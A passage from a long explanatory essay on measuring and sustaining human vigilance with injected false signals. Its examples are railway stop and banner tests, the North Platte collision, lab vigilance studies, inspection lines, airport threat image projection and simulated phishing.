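Uber had the means to collect such evidence before anyone was hurt. It employed 254 operators in Tempe and had cameras pointing at them in its test cars, so supervisors could have watched a random sample of ordinary trips and counted how often the operators looked away from the road. After the crash, the company installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send the video to a supervisor. These cameras measure how well operators watch the road, but finding out how many failures the operators would catch also requires counting the failures.

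## How railways test drivers with unannounced stop signals

A railway can measure how often its drivers miss stop signals by setting some unannounced and counting how many the drivers obey and how many they miss. Accident files don't include the number obeyed.

American railroads must run tests of this general kind. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers* (1991), a railroad must give each engineer, with limited exceptions, at least one unannounced compliance test every calendar year. Separately, a supervisor must observe each engineer at work once a year.

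Section 240.303 of the code allows three subjects for the yearly test, so an engineer could pass every year without meeting a staged red signal. The railroad can test the response to a restrictive signal, if the line has signals. It can test a rule that requires the engineer to act when conditions become less favourable than they were before the test, as when a flare appears beside the track. Or it can test a rule whose violation it blamed for accidents in the previous year.

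Railroads must test engineers without warning, spread the tests across their operating hours, and record each result on the engineer's certificate. Section 217.9, reproduced by FindLaw, covers the testing programme as a whole. The railroad must describe each test in writing, train the testing officers, and record the time, place, result and people involved. It must show these records to the Federal Railroad Administration on request, but the section does not require it to publish them, which may be one reason figures on how often engineers fail are hard to find.

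### A stop test, step by step

*Operational Testing Assessments* (1993), workshop notes for inspectors from the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, distinguishes tests from observations. In a test, a railroad officer creates a situation that calls for a particular response. An observation is an "out the window" check, such as whether a crew reports for duty on time. The notes include pages from railroads' instructions, including a stop test at an interlocking, where tracks meet and linked signals and switches prevent conflicting movements.

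The officers first arrange the signals. The simplest way is for the dispatcher, who controls signals remotely, to leave one at stop although the line beyond it is free. Officers beside the track can also "shunt" it, connecting the two rails electrically so that the track circuit registers a train and the signal changes by itself. According to Ask Trainmaster's *Banner Testing* (2013), a blog post on railroad practice, officers using a shunt must coordinate with the dispatcher and be very careful not to put an unexpected stop signal in front of a train that is running on clear signals.

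The test therefore starts at least one signal earlier. The signal before the interlocking shows Approach, the American counterpart of a British yellow, and where possible the signal before that shows a milder restriction. The crew sees the same signals it would see if another train were crossing ahead.

On one railroad's scoring sheet, the engineer must start slowing to medium speed, typically 30 mph, as the engine passes the yellow Approach signal, and be prepared to stop at the next signal. Failing to slow and failing to prepare to stop have separate codes, so an engineer can fail at the yellow signal and still stop at the red. The train must stop before any part of it passes the red signal. The crew must then wait for permission to continue, and creep forward until the train reaches the next signal. Unlike AWS or a vigilance device, this scoring checks whether the train slows for a yellow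 signal.

An engineer who runs past the red can lose the right to drive. The Code of Federal Regulations makes it an offence to pass a signal that requires a complete stop. If the railroad has reliable evidence of a violation for which the engineer's certificate could be revoked, it must suspend the certificate immediately and hold a hearing within ten days, unless the engineer agrees to a delay. Someone other than the investigating officer presides, and the railroad must prove its case. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008), a ban could then last from 15 days to three years, depending on the person's other violations in the previous three years and on any retraining.

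A supervisor riding in the cab must normally act to prevent such a violation, for instance by warning the engineer. The code exempts the supervisor from liability during a compliance test, since a warning would spoil the test.

### The banner test

A banner test checks whether a crew is watching the track itself. Railroads run it on trains moving at restricted speed, which means slow enough to stop within half the distance the crew can see, short of any train, wrongly set switch or other obstruction. Railroads also set an upper limit, usually 15 or 20 mph.

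A trainmaster, the manager in charge of train crews in an area, usually runs the test with a second manager. The dispatcher lets the train approach on a yellow signal, and the next signal allows it to continue only at restricted speed. Somewhere beyond that signal, the managers have placed a banner across the track, with reflective tape on it at night. A contributor to the forum thread *bad spot for a Banner test Csx* explains that the banner represents the rear of a train or some other obstruction.

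A tester in *bad spot for a Banner test Csx* describes a version of the banner test that begins with a flare. The flare requires the engineer to slow to restricted speed, and the tester places the banner around a curve so that the engineer can't see both at once. The tester says the aim is to see whether the engineer responds properly, and that the test would be unfair if it made a proper response impossible.

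The crew passes if the train stops without touching the banner. This is easier than obeying the rule, which requires the train to be able to stop within half the distance the crew can see. Suppose a freight train's brakes slow it by 0.3 metres per second every second, and a curve lets the crew see 100 metres ahead. To obey the rule, the train can travel at no more than about 12 mph. At 15 mph it needs 75 metres to stop, so the crew breaks the rule but stops before the banner. At 20 mph it needs 133 metres and hits the banner. A banner test can therefore catch a crew that is going much too fast or not looking, but it will miss smaller violations.

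Ask a Trainmaster reports that a railroad immediately suspends a crew that hits the banner, holds both members equally responsible, and may end the career of a repeat offender. Federal law is more lenient about banners than about stop signals, because breaking the half-the-range-of-vision rule is an offence only if it causes a reportable accident. The penalty for hitting a banner therefore seems to depend mainly on the railroad's own discipline.

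Banner tests delay traffic and take managers away from their terminals, and Ask a Trainmaster describes them as probably the hardest safety check to plan and carry out. A failed test can also inconvenience passengers. In a railway forum discussion, *"Banner"/ Efficiency/ Operating/ Performance/ Rules Tests by "Weed Weasels"*, Paul_D_North_Jr (2008) reported that an Amtrak train to San Diego had run over a banner in November 2008 while federal officials watched. The railroad apparently cancelled the train and moved its passengers to a later one.

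### Detonators and ambush checks in India

Indian railways have tested drivers with detonators, flat discs that clip to the rail and explode loudly under a wheel. Crossing keepers and station staff keep them to stop trains in an emergency. A crossing keeper puts one on the rail 600 metres from the crossing and three more, ten metres apart, at about 1,200 metres. A driver who hears them has to brake.

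The detonators expire after five years. According to the Indian magazine Swarajya, M.K. Agarwal, the chief safety officer of the Northeast Frontier Railway, told The Hindu that staff usually use up the old ones in surprise tests of train crews and station staff. Agarwal spoke for only one of India's railway zones and gave no test results. A bang under the wheels is much harder to miss than a red light, so the test measures whether drivers know what to do more than whether they are keeping a lookout.

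In July 2025, after some divisions reported more SPADs, India's railway ministry ordered all zones to check crews' alertness at red signals for 15 days. According to The Week's *Check loco pilots' alertness at red signal*, officials were to check how crews controlled their trains at red and yellow signals and on slopes, and whether the assistant driver kept a hand on the emergency brake valve when approaching a restrictive signal. These were checks of ordinary driving, with no mention of staged signals. The press reported the campaign on its second day, so crews could easily have learned of it.

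South Central Railway's *Fly Leaf No. 02 of 2025* (2025) tells inspectors to carry out "ambush checks" by day and night with speed guns and breath-testing equipment. Under the American regulator's definitions, these checks are also observations, even though they are unannounced.

Counts of signals passed at danger (SPADs) would be unlikely to show whether a 15-day campaign worked. ETV Bharat reports 35 to 39 SPADs a year nationwide from 2020–21 to 2024–25. That is an average of about 1.5 every 15 days, so even if a campaign prevented all of them, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

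### What a false stop can measure

A staged stop signal is safe because the dispatcher keeps the track beyond it clear, so a driver who fails to stop does no harm. A driver who obeys it only makes an unnecessary stop. However, a sudden red signal could lead to emergency braking, and the dispatcher still has to keep other trains away from the stopped train.

A railway can test drivers with an unexpected stop signal, but it could not safely show them a green signal with a train standing beyond it. That second kind of failure matters most for automation complacency, because the equipment wrongly shows that all is well and the driver has to notice. A stop test measures only whether drivers respond to a warning that looks correct. It can detect drivers who habitually acknowledge the horn and carry on, but not those who rely on the horn to sound.

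The banner test comes closer, because the signal allows the train to proceed and nothing in the cab warns of the banner. But the crew still knows from the signal to expect an obstruction. A railway could get closer still by silencing the AWS horn at a staged yellow signal with clear track beyond. Drivers who had come to rely on the horn would tend to miss the signal. Robinson and colleagues did something similar with silent magnets in their simulator, where no real train lost its protection.

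Where ATP or positive train control would stop the train anyway, the stop reveals little about the driver, so the tester has to look at when the driver began to brake. For the 100 mph train in the earlier example, the equipment intervenes about 1,430 metres from the red signal. A driver who plans a gentler stop, slowing by 0.5 metres per second every second, starts braking at about 2,000 metres, nearly 13 seconds earlier. The train's event recorder can show this difference and whether a warning sounded before the driver braked. Banner tests lose less of their value, because the equipment has no information about the banner and will let a slow train run into it.

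Recorders also store the driver's response to every real restrictive signal, so for routine signals they provide a far larger sample than one staged test a year. Staged tests are more useful for situations that seldom arise naturally, and railroads often use them for rules covering such situations, according to the regulator's 1993 notes.

People set up all of these tests. Sections 217.9 and 240.303 both cover tests that railroads run, and neither mentions equipment that automatically generates false cab signals to see whether the engineer reacts. A vigilance device's prompts are different because they give no false information about the track. For its study of one such device, *Test of Alerter Emergency Braking System* (1990), the Federal Railroad Administration planned to use 16 working enginemen in a locomotive simulator.

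### How many failures to expect

A railroad can learn little about an individual engineer from one test a year. An engineer who would fail 1% of tests has a 90% chance of passing ten in a row. Results from a whole railroad are more informative, if failures are common enough to count.

Overrunning a red signal is probably too rare for tests to show whether it is becoming more or less common. Going by the Dutch figures, drivers there overran about one in every 20,000 to 30,000 red signals. If American engineers did equally well, a railroad that gave 5,000 engineers one stop test a year would see a failure every four to six years. A year without failures would still show, with 95% confidence, that engineers overrun fewer than about one test signal in 1,700. Late braking after a yellow signal is probably much more frequent, so railroads would learn more by counting that.

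The Federal Railroad Administration told its inspectors in 1993 that a testing programme should produce some failures, and that they might want to accompany an official who reported none. This advice is sensible for rules that people often break, but an honest tester of stop signals could easily go a whole career without recording a failure. An official who has to report failures will find them more easily by testing other rules. A contributor to the 2008 forum discussion described officers who came out of hiding, praised the crew and handed out coffee mugs, but failed one member for not wearing ear plugs and another for giving a car count incorrectly.

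### Secrecy and weak programmes

The 1993 notes describe secrecy as essential, because crews that know about a test will follow the rules during it. Inspectors were to check that the railroad's officer did not reveal the test by radio or telephone, for instance by telling the dispatcher why he wanted a list of approaching trains. The regulator warned that once a crew had seen the testers, "the word will spread" and further tests at that time would be worthless.

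The way a test is set up can also lead crews to expect it. Ask a Trainmaster explains that a crew facing several miles at restricted speed often asks to wait for a better signal, and the dispatcher usually agrees. If the dispatcher refuses for no clear reason, the crew expects a banner. The blog's author would be happy for every crew to expect a banner whenever it runs at restricted speed.

That attitude makes sense if the purpose is to keep crews careful, but it makes the test an unreliable measure of how often they fail to stop. If half the crews guess that a banner is coming and all of them stop, the recorded failure rate will be half the rate among crews that suspect nothing. The rate on ordinary days could be higher still, because even a crew that has not guessed knows that tests exist.

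The timing of tests also introduces error. A brakeman in the forum discussion said local and yard crews got the most tests because they started work at the same time every day and were easy to find. Under the 1993 notes, federal inspectors were to ask whether railroads did all their testing on weekdays in office hours. Testing only at those times would miss tired drivers at night, when attention is likely to be worst.

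Quotas encourage managers to run tests, but also to choose the easiest ones. The regulator asked its inspectors to check that officers met their quotas and to ignore impressive totals, since many of the "tests" might be only observations. It also told them to look for tests that several supervisors had claimed and results that officers had falsified.

These problems persisted in 2008, when the Federal Railroad Administration reported weaknesses in how nearly all railroads oversaw and carried out their testing programmes, although most programmes were excellent on paper. Some testing officers were not competent to run tests. Some railroads treated the requirement as a "numbers-generating exercise" and did few meaningful tests. Many railroads found few violations where federal inspectors found many.

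That last comparison has a weakness, because federal inspectors concentrate on places with higher risk and should expect to find more problems there. The regulator was also concerned mostly with switches that crews set by hand, and hardly with signals. Better stop-signal tests would not have prevented the 2005 accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, where a crew left such a switch in the wrong position. The next train ran into a parked one, and the collision released chlorine. Nine people died.

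From 2009, federal rules required railroads to train their testing officers and to focus tests on the rules whose violation causes the most accidents. Larger freight railroads also have to review their programmes every quarter and list how many tests each officer carried out. Listing the numbers may stop officers from neglecting their tests, but it also gives them another reason to care about how many they carry out.

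Federal inspectors still depend on the railroads to stage the tests. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Operating Practices Compliance Manual* (2012) makes observing railroad managers as they conduct tests a national priority, but forbids inspectors to handle stop banners or signal shunts. In 1993, inspectors commonly gave a railroad one or two weeks' notice of such a visit, so managers could prepare for it, much as a crew behaves well when it knows about a test.

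Crews' opinions of the tests vary. They have an unflattering nickname, "weed weasel", for a manager who hides beside the track. One reader of Ask a Trainmaster recalled an engineer who stopped for a test signal, took the jumper cables that a manager had used to shunt the track, and drove off with them. In the 2008 discussion, one railroader said he treated every train as a test and didn't mind as long as he passed. Another contributor preferred the airline practice of analysing flight recorder data without identifying the pilots, and using the results for training. People who post on railway forums may not be typical, so these comments don't show how common each attitude is.

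None of this is good evidence that staged tests prevent accidents. In 1993 the regulator called them one of the most effective ways to ensure compliance, but it gave no figures. A railroad could investigate this by varying the number of tests across divisions and using event recorders to compare how crews respond to real signals.

### The false signals near North Platte

If test signals are false alarms, frequent tests might teach drivers to ignore real signals. In the best-known case, false signals apparently had this effect before a collision on the Union Pacific Railroad, although they came from poor maintenance, not tests. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear End Collision and Derailment of Two Union Pacific Freight Trains* (1987) describes the case in detail.

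On 10 July 1986, in thick fog near North Platte, Nebraska, a coal train hit the back of a stationary freight train and killed a brakeman. Signals in the cab repeated those beside the track. When the cab signal became more restrictive, a whistle sounded and the engineer had six seconds to move a lever to stop the brakes from coming on. As with AWS, the engineer could move the lever and continue at the same speed.

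The coal train had just come off a 160-mile branch where, the engineer said, false restrictive signals appeared in the cab 10 to 15 times every trip. Loose or broken wires and excess ballast (the stone around the track) caused them. He said he no longer obeyed the restrictive cab signals there. The false signals did not occur on the main line where the collision happened, but he drove only 14 miles on it after each run on the branch.

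The recorder showed the train passing a yellow signal and then a red one, both at 40 mph. The engineer should have slowed to 30 mph immediately at the yellow. In a later simulation, a train that passed the red signal at 36 mph and braked fully stopped 364 feet short of the caboose, so obeying the yellow signal would very probably have prevented the collision.

The board used signal detection research to explain his behaviour. It said that an operator who gets many false alarms and is not penalised for ignoring them becomes less sensitive to their meaning and takes greater risks. In the terms used earlier, this sounds more like a change of criterion than of sensitivity. The engineer could presumably still tell yellow from green, but no longer treated yellow as enough reason to slow down.

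Two other facts make the explanation less certain. The engineer had also exceeded speed limits set in written orders, including a 30 mph limit that he ran through at 41 mph, and he had not learned to doubt those orders from false alarms. The engineer of another coal train, which had come off the same branch shortly before, slowed for the restrictive signals in the same fog. In its analysis, the board called conditioning by false signals "possible" and could not rule out distraction or fatigue. Its formal finding, that the false signals had resulted in the engineer disregarding valid ones, was firmer and less well supported by the analysis.

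After an accident in 1979, the National Transportation Safety Board asked Union Pacific to monitor whether crews followed the rules. The railroad replied in 1981 that it was doing extensive efficiency testing, as the industry calls these tests, and that a vice president reviewed the results every month. The board accepted this reply. After the 1986 collision, the board concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1987) that either these measures had not proved effective or the railroad had not carried them out properly.

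The evidence from before the collision is more damaging to the testing programme than the collision itself. One collision can't show that a programme has failed, since even a good one will not prevent every accident. But the false signals had continued for 18 months, and the supervisor of engineers did not know that some engineers misunderstood the cab signal rules. He reviewed five or six recorder tapes a month, but none came from locomotives that recorded the cab signals. The railroad also had to repair the track and wiring, so testing the engineers on that branch would not have been enough.

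Staged tests are unlikely to do the same damage at their current frequency. An engineer who made 100 trips a year over the branch would have met 1,000 to 1,500 false signals, whereas federal law requires only one unannounced test a year. Ignoring the false signals had done the engineer no harm, while an engineer who runs past a staged red signal may lose the right to drive. Officers also tell the crew afterwards that it was a test, so the crew has no reason to think the signal was faulty. Much more frequent tests would be riskier, especially if drivers learned to recognise them or nobody followed up the failures.

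## Injected targets in inspection, airport screening and training

One staged stop signal a year probably does little to keep a train driver alert on other days. Airports inject false targets far more often, typically into 1% to 4% of bags, partly in the hope that screeners who regularly find fake guns will be better prepared for a real one.

Injected faults can measure people's attention, sustain it, or teach people what failures look like. The evidence is much stronger for measuring attention than for sustaining it.

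### Artificial signals in the laboratory

In a 1959 US Naval Research Laboratory report, Garvey, Taylor and Newlin proposed "artificial signals" as an aid to monitoring. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes an experiment in which Wilkinson tested the idea in 1964. People listened to tones against background noise for an hour and had to tell tones lasting 0.37 seconds from tones lasting 0.5 seconds. In some sessions, Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones. One group received full feedback on its performance, another partial feedback and a third none.

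People detected more of the real signals when Wilkinson added artificial ones, and feedback helped further. They also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they had lowered their criterion for reporting a signal. A lower criterion makes sense because a listener who can't tell an artificial signal from a real one learns that signals are common.

Reece's second experiment supports this explanation. As the session went on, she made real signals more frequent in one condition and artificial signals more frequent in another. Both changes kept the observers' criterion steady and reduced the usual decline in detections.

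It is less clear whether artificial signals help when people can recognise them. Wilkinson gave another group artificial tones of 0.66 seconds with full feedback. Reece reports that these worked even better than identical signals, but Wilkinson's abstract contradicts this.

Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, found no benefit from recognisable false signals. They ran fourteen experiments for the US Army with National Guard trainees, who watched a ring of 20 lamps light up in turn and pressed a button when one failed to light. In one experiment, 80 trainees watched for 135 minutes, with 12 real signals an hour. Two groups also had to respond to false signals from a separate indicator light, 12 or 6 times an hour, and a third had to switch off a loud tone. None of these three groups detected significantly more real signals than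 the group with no false signals, and they tended to do slightly worse.

Prompts from a train's vigilance device are recognisable in the same way. If the result also holds for train drivers, answering the buzzer may show that a driver is awake without making the driver better at noticing signals.

Too many artificial signals may also do harm. Reece's review cites a study by Budin in which a few artificial signals steadied performance but many made the decline worse. Reece also reviews a study by Baker and O'Hanlon, who showed observers a reference display beside the main one as the artificial signal. Average detection did not differ significantly among their four groups.

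Injected signals may help partly because they make feedback possible, since an experimenter who injects a signal knows the right answer. Most research has found that feedback helps vigilance, but Bergum and Lehr found no significant gain when they told trainees how they had done on half or all of the signals. In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) ask whether feedback works by informing people or motivating them. If it mostly motivates them, a manager might get the same effect without injected signals. In another of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, a lieutenant colonel or a sergeant visited each trainee about four times and pointed out missed signals. These trainees detected significantly more signals than unsupervised ones.

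### Marked defects on an inspection line

A factory can apply the same idea by adding a steady stream of defective parts to the line, each with a mark that lets a machine remove any the inspector misses. The inspector sees more defects, and the factory can measure the inspector's miss rate, which is hard to measure from real defects because nobody counts the ones that slip through.

Suppose an inspector catches 80 of 100 marked parts and also finds 40 real defects. If the real defects are as easy to spot as the marked parts, there were probably about 50 of them, and about 10 got through. If the marked parts are easier to spot, the true number that got through is higher.

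Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, saw no reason why Wilkinson's technique should not work on a real line, provided that the factory could separate the artificial defects from the real ones and that false alarms were not expensive.

The second condition is hard to meet if injection only lowers the criterion. The checker in the earlier table, for whom a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm, would miss 56% of defects and reject 1.6% of good parts when one part in 1,000 is defective. If the factory added marked parts until 3% of all parts were defective, and the checker adopted the criterion that suits this rate, the checker would miss only 6% of the real defects but reject 33% of the good parts.

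For every million ordinary parts, the checker catches about 500 more real defects and rejects about 315,000 more good parts. That is about 630 extra false alarms for each extra defect caught, which is not worthwhile if a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Injection that works this way makes sense only if misses are far more harmful than that, or if the inspector's criterion was too strict to begin with. A factory could also tell inspectors to reject more parts, although they may not find that instruction easy to follow.

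The factory studies that Embrey reviews varied the real defect rate or the feedback, not the number of injected defects, so they are only indirect evidence for the proposal. When Fox and Haslegrave had people inspect stationary screws, the inspectors detected a larger share of the defects as defects became more common. On a moving conveyor, the defect rate made no significant difference, perhaps because belt speed mattered more.

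Harris compared inspectors working at four defect rates and concluded that accuracy fell as defects became rarer. Baker and Schuck reanalysed his data and found no significant change in sensitivity, so the inspectors appear to have changed only their criterion for reporting a defect. Embrey points out that Baker and Schuck did not check whether their version of signal detection theory fitted the data.

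Feedback may improve inspectors' sensitivity as well as change their criterion. Drury and Addison studied glass inspection at a factory where special examiners rechecked samples of the inspectors' work. After the factory began giving inspectors the results, their sensitivity rose significantly. They also began adjusting their criterion to the quality of the incoming glass, as theory recommends. Embrey was not sure why sensitivity rose, but suggested that the examiners may have taught the inspectors what the critical defects looked like. The study combined results from many inspectors, which hides differences between them.

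A factory can also catch more defects by inspecting the parts again. In Belbin's study of ball bearings, the first inspection found 63% of the defects and a second found another 16%. The second inspection therefore caught 43% of the defects the first had missed, without the use of artificial defects. However, the factory has to pay for a whole extra inspection.

### Rare targets and bursts of practice

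The best-known experiments on rare targets come from the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The miss rate was higher at 1% prevalence, but the volunteers missed a tool in only 0.3% of all pictures, compared with 3.5% at 50% prevalence. A more reliable machine likewise raises the miss rate without increasing misses overall.

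Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues continued with simulated baggage X-rays in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). They concluded that rarity had changed the searchers' criterion, not their sensitivity. Several attempts to improve that criterion failed, but it did improve when the search was interrupted with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people received full feedback. The searchers then kept the better criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

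Some of the misses in such experiments may occur because people who have said "no" a hundred times in a row press the key before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their previous answer, which removed most of the effect of rarity in a fairly simple task. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder, baggage-like searches, even when they could correct themselves. The group also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners, so it isn't confined to students.

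Older research gives some support to the idea behind the bursts. Colquhoun and Baddeley, whose work Reece reviews, gave people a practice session in which signals made up either 18% or 2% of events. Those who had practised with frequent signals detected more in the main session, whatever the signal rate there. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, cites several experiments with the same result. However, Bergum and Lehr found no significant carry-over when 80 trainees switched between 24 and 6 signals an hour.

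How long the benefit lasts is uncertain. In Colquhoun and Baddeley's work, performance during the main session fell most in the groups whose signal rate had changed since practice, including those who went from frequent signals to rare ones. People may gradually learn that the signal rate differs from the one in practice. If so, they would need repeated bursts of practice, as in Wolfe's experiments.

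With bursts, an employer doesn't have to hide false targets in real work. An inspector could spend a few minutes on prepared examples and then return to the line. But inspectors who know they are practising may be unusually careful, so bursts are better for sustaining attention than for measuring it.

### How airports project threats into bags

Airports have made artificial signals a routine part of baggage screening. Threat image projection (TIP) is software in the X-ray machine that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into images of passengers' bags. Britain requires it for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* by QinetiQ, a defence technology company that supports the programme.

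Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how threat image projection worked at one European airport. Screeners logged in with a personal identifier and inspected bags for about 20 minutes before moving to another job at the checkpoint. For 2.9% of the bags, the software picked a threat from a library of about 1,000 images and placed it at a random position in the X-ray image.

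A screener who noticed something suspicious pressed a button, and the machine immediately showed whether it was a projected threat. If it was, the screener had to inspect the bag again without the projected image, in case the bag also held a real threat. If not, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. The software recorded each projected threat as a hit or a miss.

Under European rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must retrain, and at many airports must pass a test before returning to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Bergum and Lehr's experiments suggest some caution about rewards. They paid trainees 20 cents for each detection and charged them the same for each miss. These trainees beat an unpaid group only in the first 20 minutes, and when the payments stopped, they did worse than people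 who had never been paid.

#### How many images a fair score needs

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some projected threats are much easier to see than others. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. If a score based on a certain number of images has reliability *r*, a score based on *k* times as many has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Buser and colleagues checked this formula against 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years and found that it fitted well.

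In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Reaching 0.9 would take almost four times as many images, according to the formula. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the screener. The average screener saw 345 projected threats in half a year, while a train driver who faces one staged test a year would need 93 years to reach 93 tests.

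Even so, the scores became less useful over time. Hit rates rose until most screeners were near the top of the scale, and differences between them became hard to measure. In the last half-year, the scores needed 324 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The screeners may have improved, or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the library each year, but an average screener would have seen about 2,800 projected threats over the four years, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each.

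To make scores fair, an earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), similarly recommended combining data over time and using a large library that represents the items screeners must find. According to Buser and colleagues, it found adequate reliability for checked baggage but not for cabin bags.

#### Projected threats and real objects

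A reliable score is useful only if it predicts how well screeners find real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared nearly 1,200 of these tests with the screeners' scores on projected threats in the six months before and after. Screeners passed 79% of the tests. The odds of passing were a little under 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in the projected-threat score, after adjusting for the type of item and the difficulty of the test.

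For a test that the average screener passes 79% of the time, this means that a screener one standard deviation above average passes about 85% of the time and a screener one standard deviation below passes about 72%. The score clearly helps predict who will pass, but a screener with a good score can still miss a real weapon. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite work by Mitroff and others that found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert test results in one data set and no correlation in another.

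The scores also overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the covert items, so a manager should not expect someone who scores 90% to find 90% of real weapons.

One likely reason is that many projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely situation. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

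Besides inflating the scores, unrealistic images could train screeners to look for flaws in the images rather than for threats. Schwaninger, whom Buser and colleagues cite, warned that if screeners only ever meet projected threats, they may assume a bag is safe when the machine indicates that it did not project anything. Regular covert tests with real objects give screeners a reason to keep searching.

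The data from this airport cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. The machines counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many of those bags held too much liquid or a laptop the passenger should have taken out, so the count does not give a false alarm rate. A screener who flags anything slightly odd would do well on both projected threats and covert tests. Part of the link between the two scores could therefore reflect willingness to flag bags rather than skill at recognising weapons. Systems for checked baggage can avoid this by showing whole prepared images, some with a threat and some without.

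#### Does projection improve detection?

Airports also use TIP to sustain attention, but the evidence that this works is much weaker. QinetiQ, which sells the service, lists better motivation and vigilance among TIP's benefits but gives no trial results on its page. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that frequent feedback should motivate screeners and that more frequent targets should counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. Both arguments are plausible, but even with TIP, threats appear in only 1% to 4% of bags. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10%.

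Projection does not fully prevent attention from fading either, though it can measure the decline. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study that used projection data from airport checkpoints to track screeners' performance. Detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, although the screeners knew that projected threats could appear at any time.

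There seems to be no published trial in which an airport switched projection off for randomly chosen screeners and compared how many real objects each group found. In such a trial, if screeners passed 79% of covert tests without projection and 84% with it, the airport would need about 950 tests in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied would take more than six years to run that many at its X-ray positions, so several airports would have to take part.

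### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Injected failures may be more useful before people start work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could make mistakes.

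The researchers recorded which plant readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to verify it, so they did not have to infer complacency from a missed failure. This comparison is close to the standard Moray's argument requires, although it does not allow for the effort of checking. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked significantly more than those who had only been warned, but still less than full verification required.

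Later, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis during the main task. Those who followed it tended to have checked least, although many who checked too little did not follow it. With 24 participants, the experiment could hardly show whether the training reduced the number who accepted wrong advice. It does suggest that experiencing a failure changes behaviour in a way that a verbal warning does not.

This kind of training also lets people meet their first failure, the one they often handle worst, where it does no harm. But the gain could fade. A trainee who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees one failure in 20 training cases might reasonably estimate the rate at about 9%. If the next 980 cases at work are all correct, the estimate falls to 0.2%, and a sensible person would check much less. Refresher training could remind people what a failure looks like, but if it makes failures seem much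 more common than they are, people may waste effort on checks or stop trusting a good machine.

What trainees learn also depends on which failures the trainer chooses. A trainee who has seen wrong diagnoses may learn to check a diagnosis against the plant readings, but learn little about noticing a fault when the aid gives no warning.

### Simulated phishing

Many employers inject false targets into their staff's email to test and teach them. Real phishing emails imitate messages from a bank, a colleague or the IT department to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The employer sends a harmless imitation, records who clicks on the link and usually shows those people a page explaining what they should have noticed.

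Phishing training works poorly. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through ten simulated attacks over eight months. Employees who received training were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for an attack than those who received none. Most people who reached the training page left it within a minute.

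*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reported a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at a large company. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw an explanatory page, which did not make them more resistant and may have made them more likely to fall for later emails. The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense of security.

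Fake-email training differs greatly from airport screening. A screener sees hundreds of projected threats in half a year and gets feedback within seconds, as part of the task. An office worker gets about one fake email a month, and most programmes show the lesson only to those who click. People who ignore the email, whether they recognised it or never opened it, learn nothing. The small gains from this training are therefore weak evidence against injected faults with frequent feedback, but they do count against the hope that occasional tests will teach people to be careful.

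Simulated phishing is also a poor measure unless the employer controls the difficulty of the emails. In the hospital trial, fewer than 2% of employees fell for an email about updating their email password, while about 31% fell for one about the holiday policy. An employer who sent the harder email one year and the easier one the next would see a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Colleagues also warn each other about suspicious messages, much as train crews do about a banner test.

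Employees' reports of suspicious emails may be more valuable to an employer than a low click rate. In the Swiss-led study, Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting such emails. Employees kept using it throughout the study, and their reports were numerous, fast and accurate enough for the company to detect new phishing campaigns. A company can block a malicious email for everyone after a few reports, so its safety does not depend on every employee noticing every attack.

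## How well people catch the errors of AI advice

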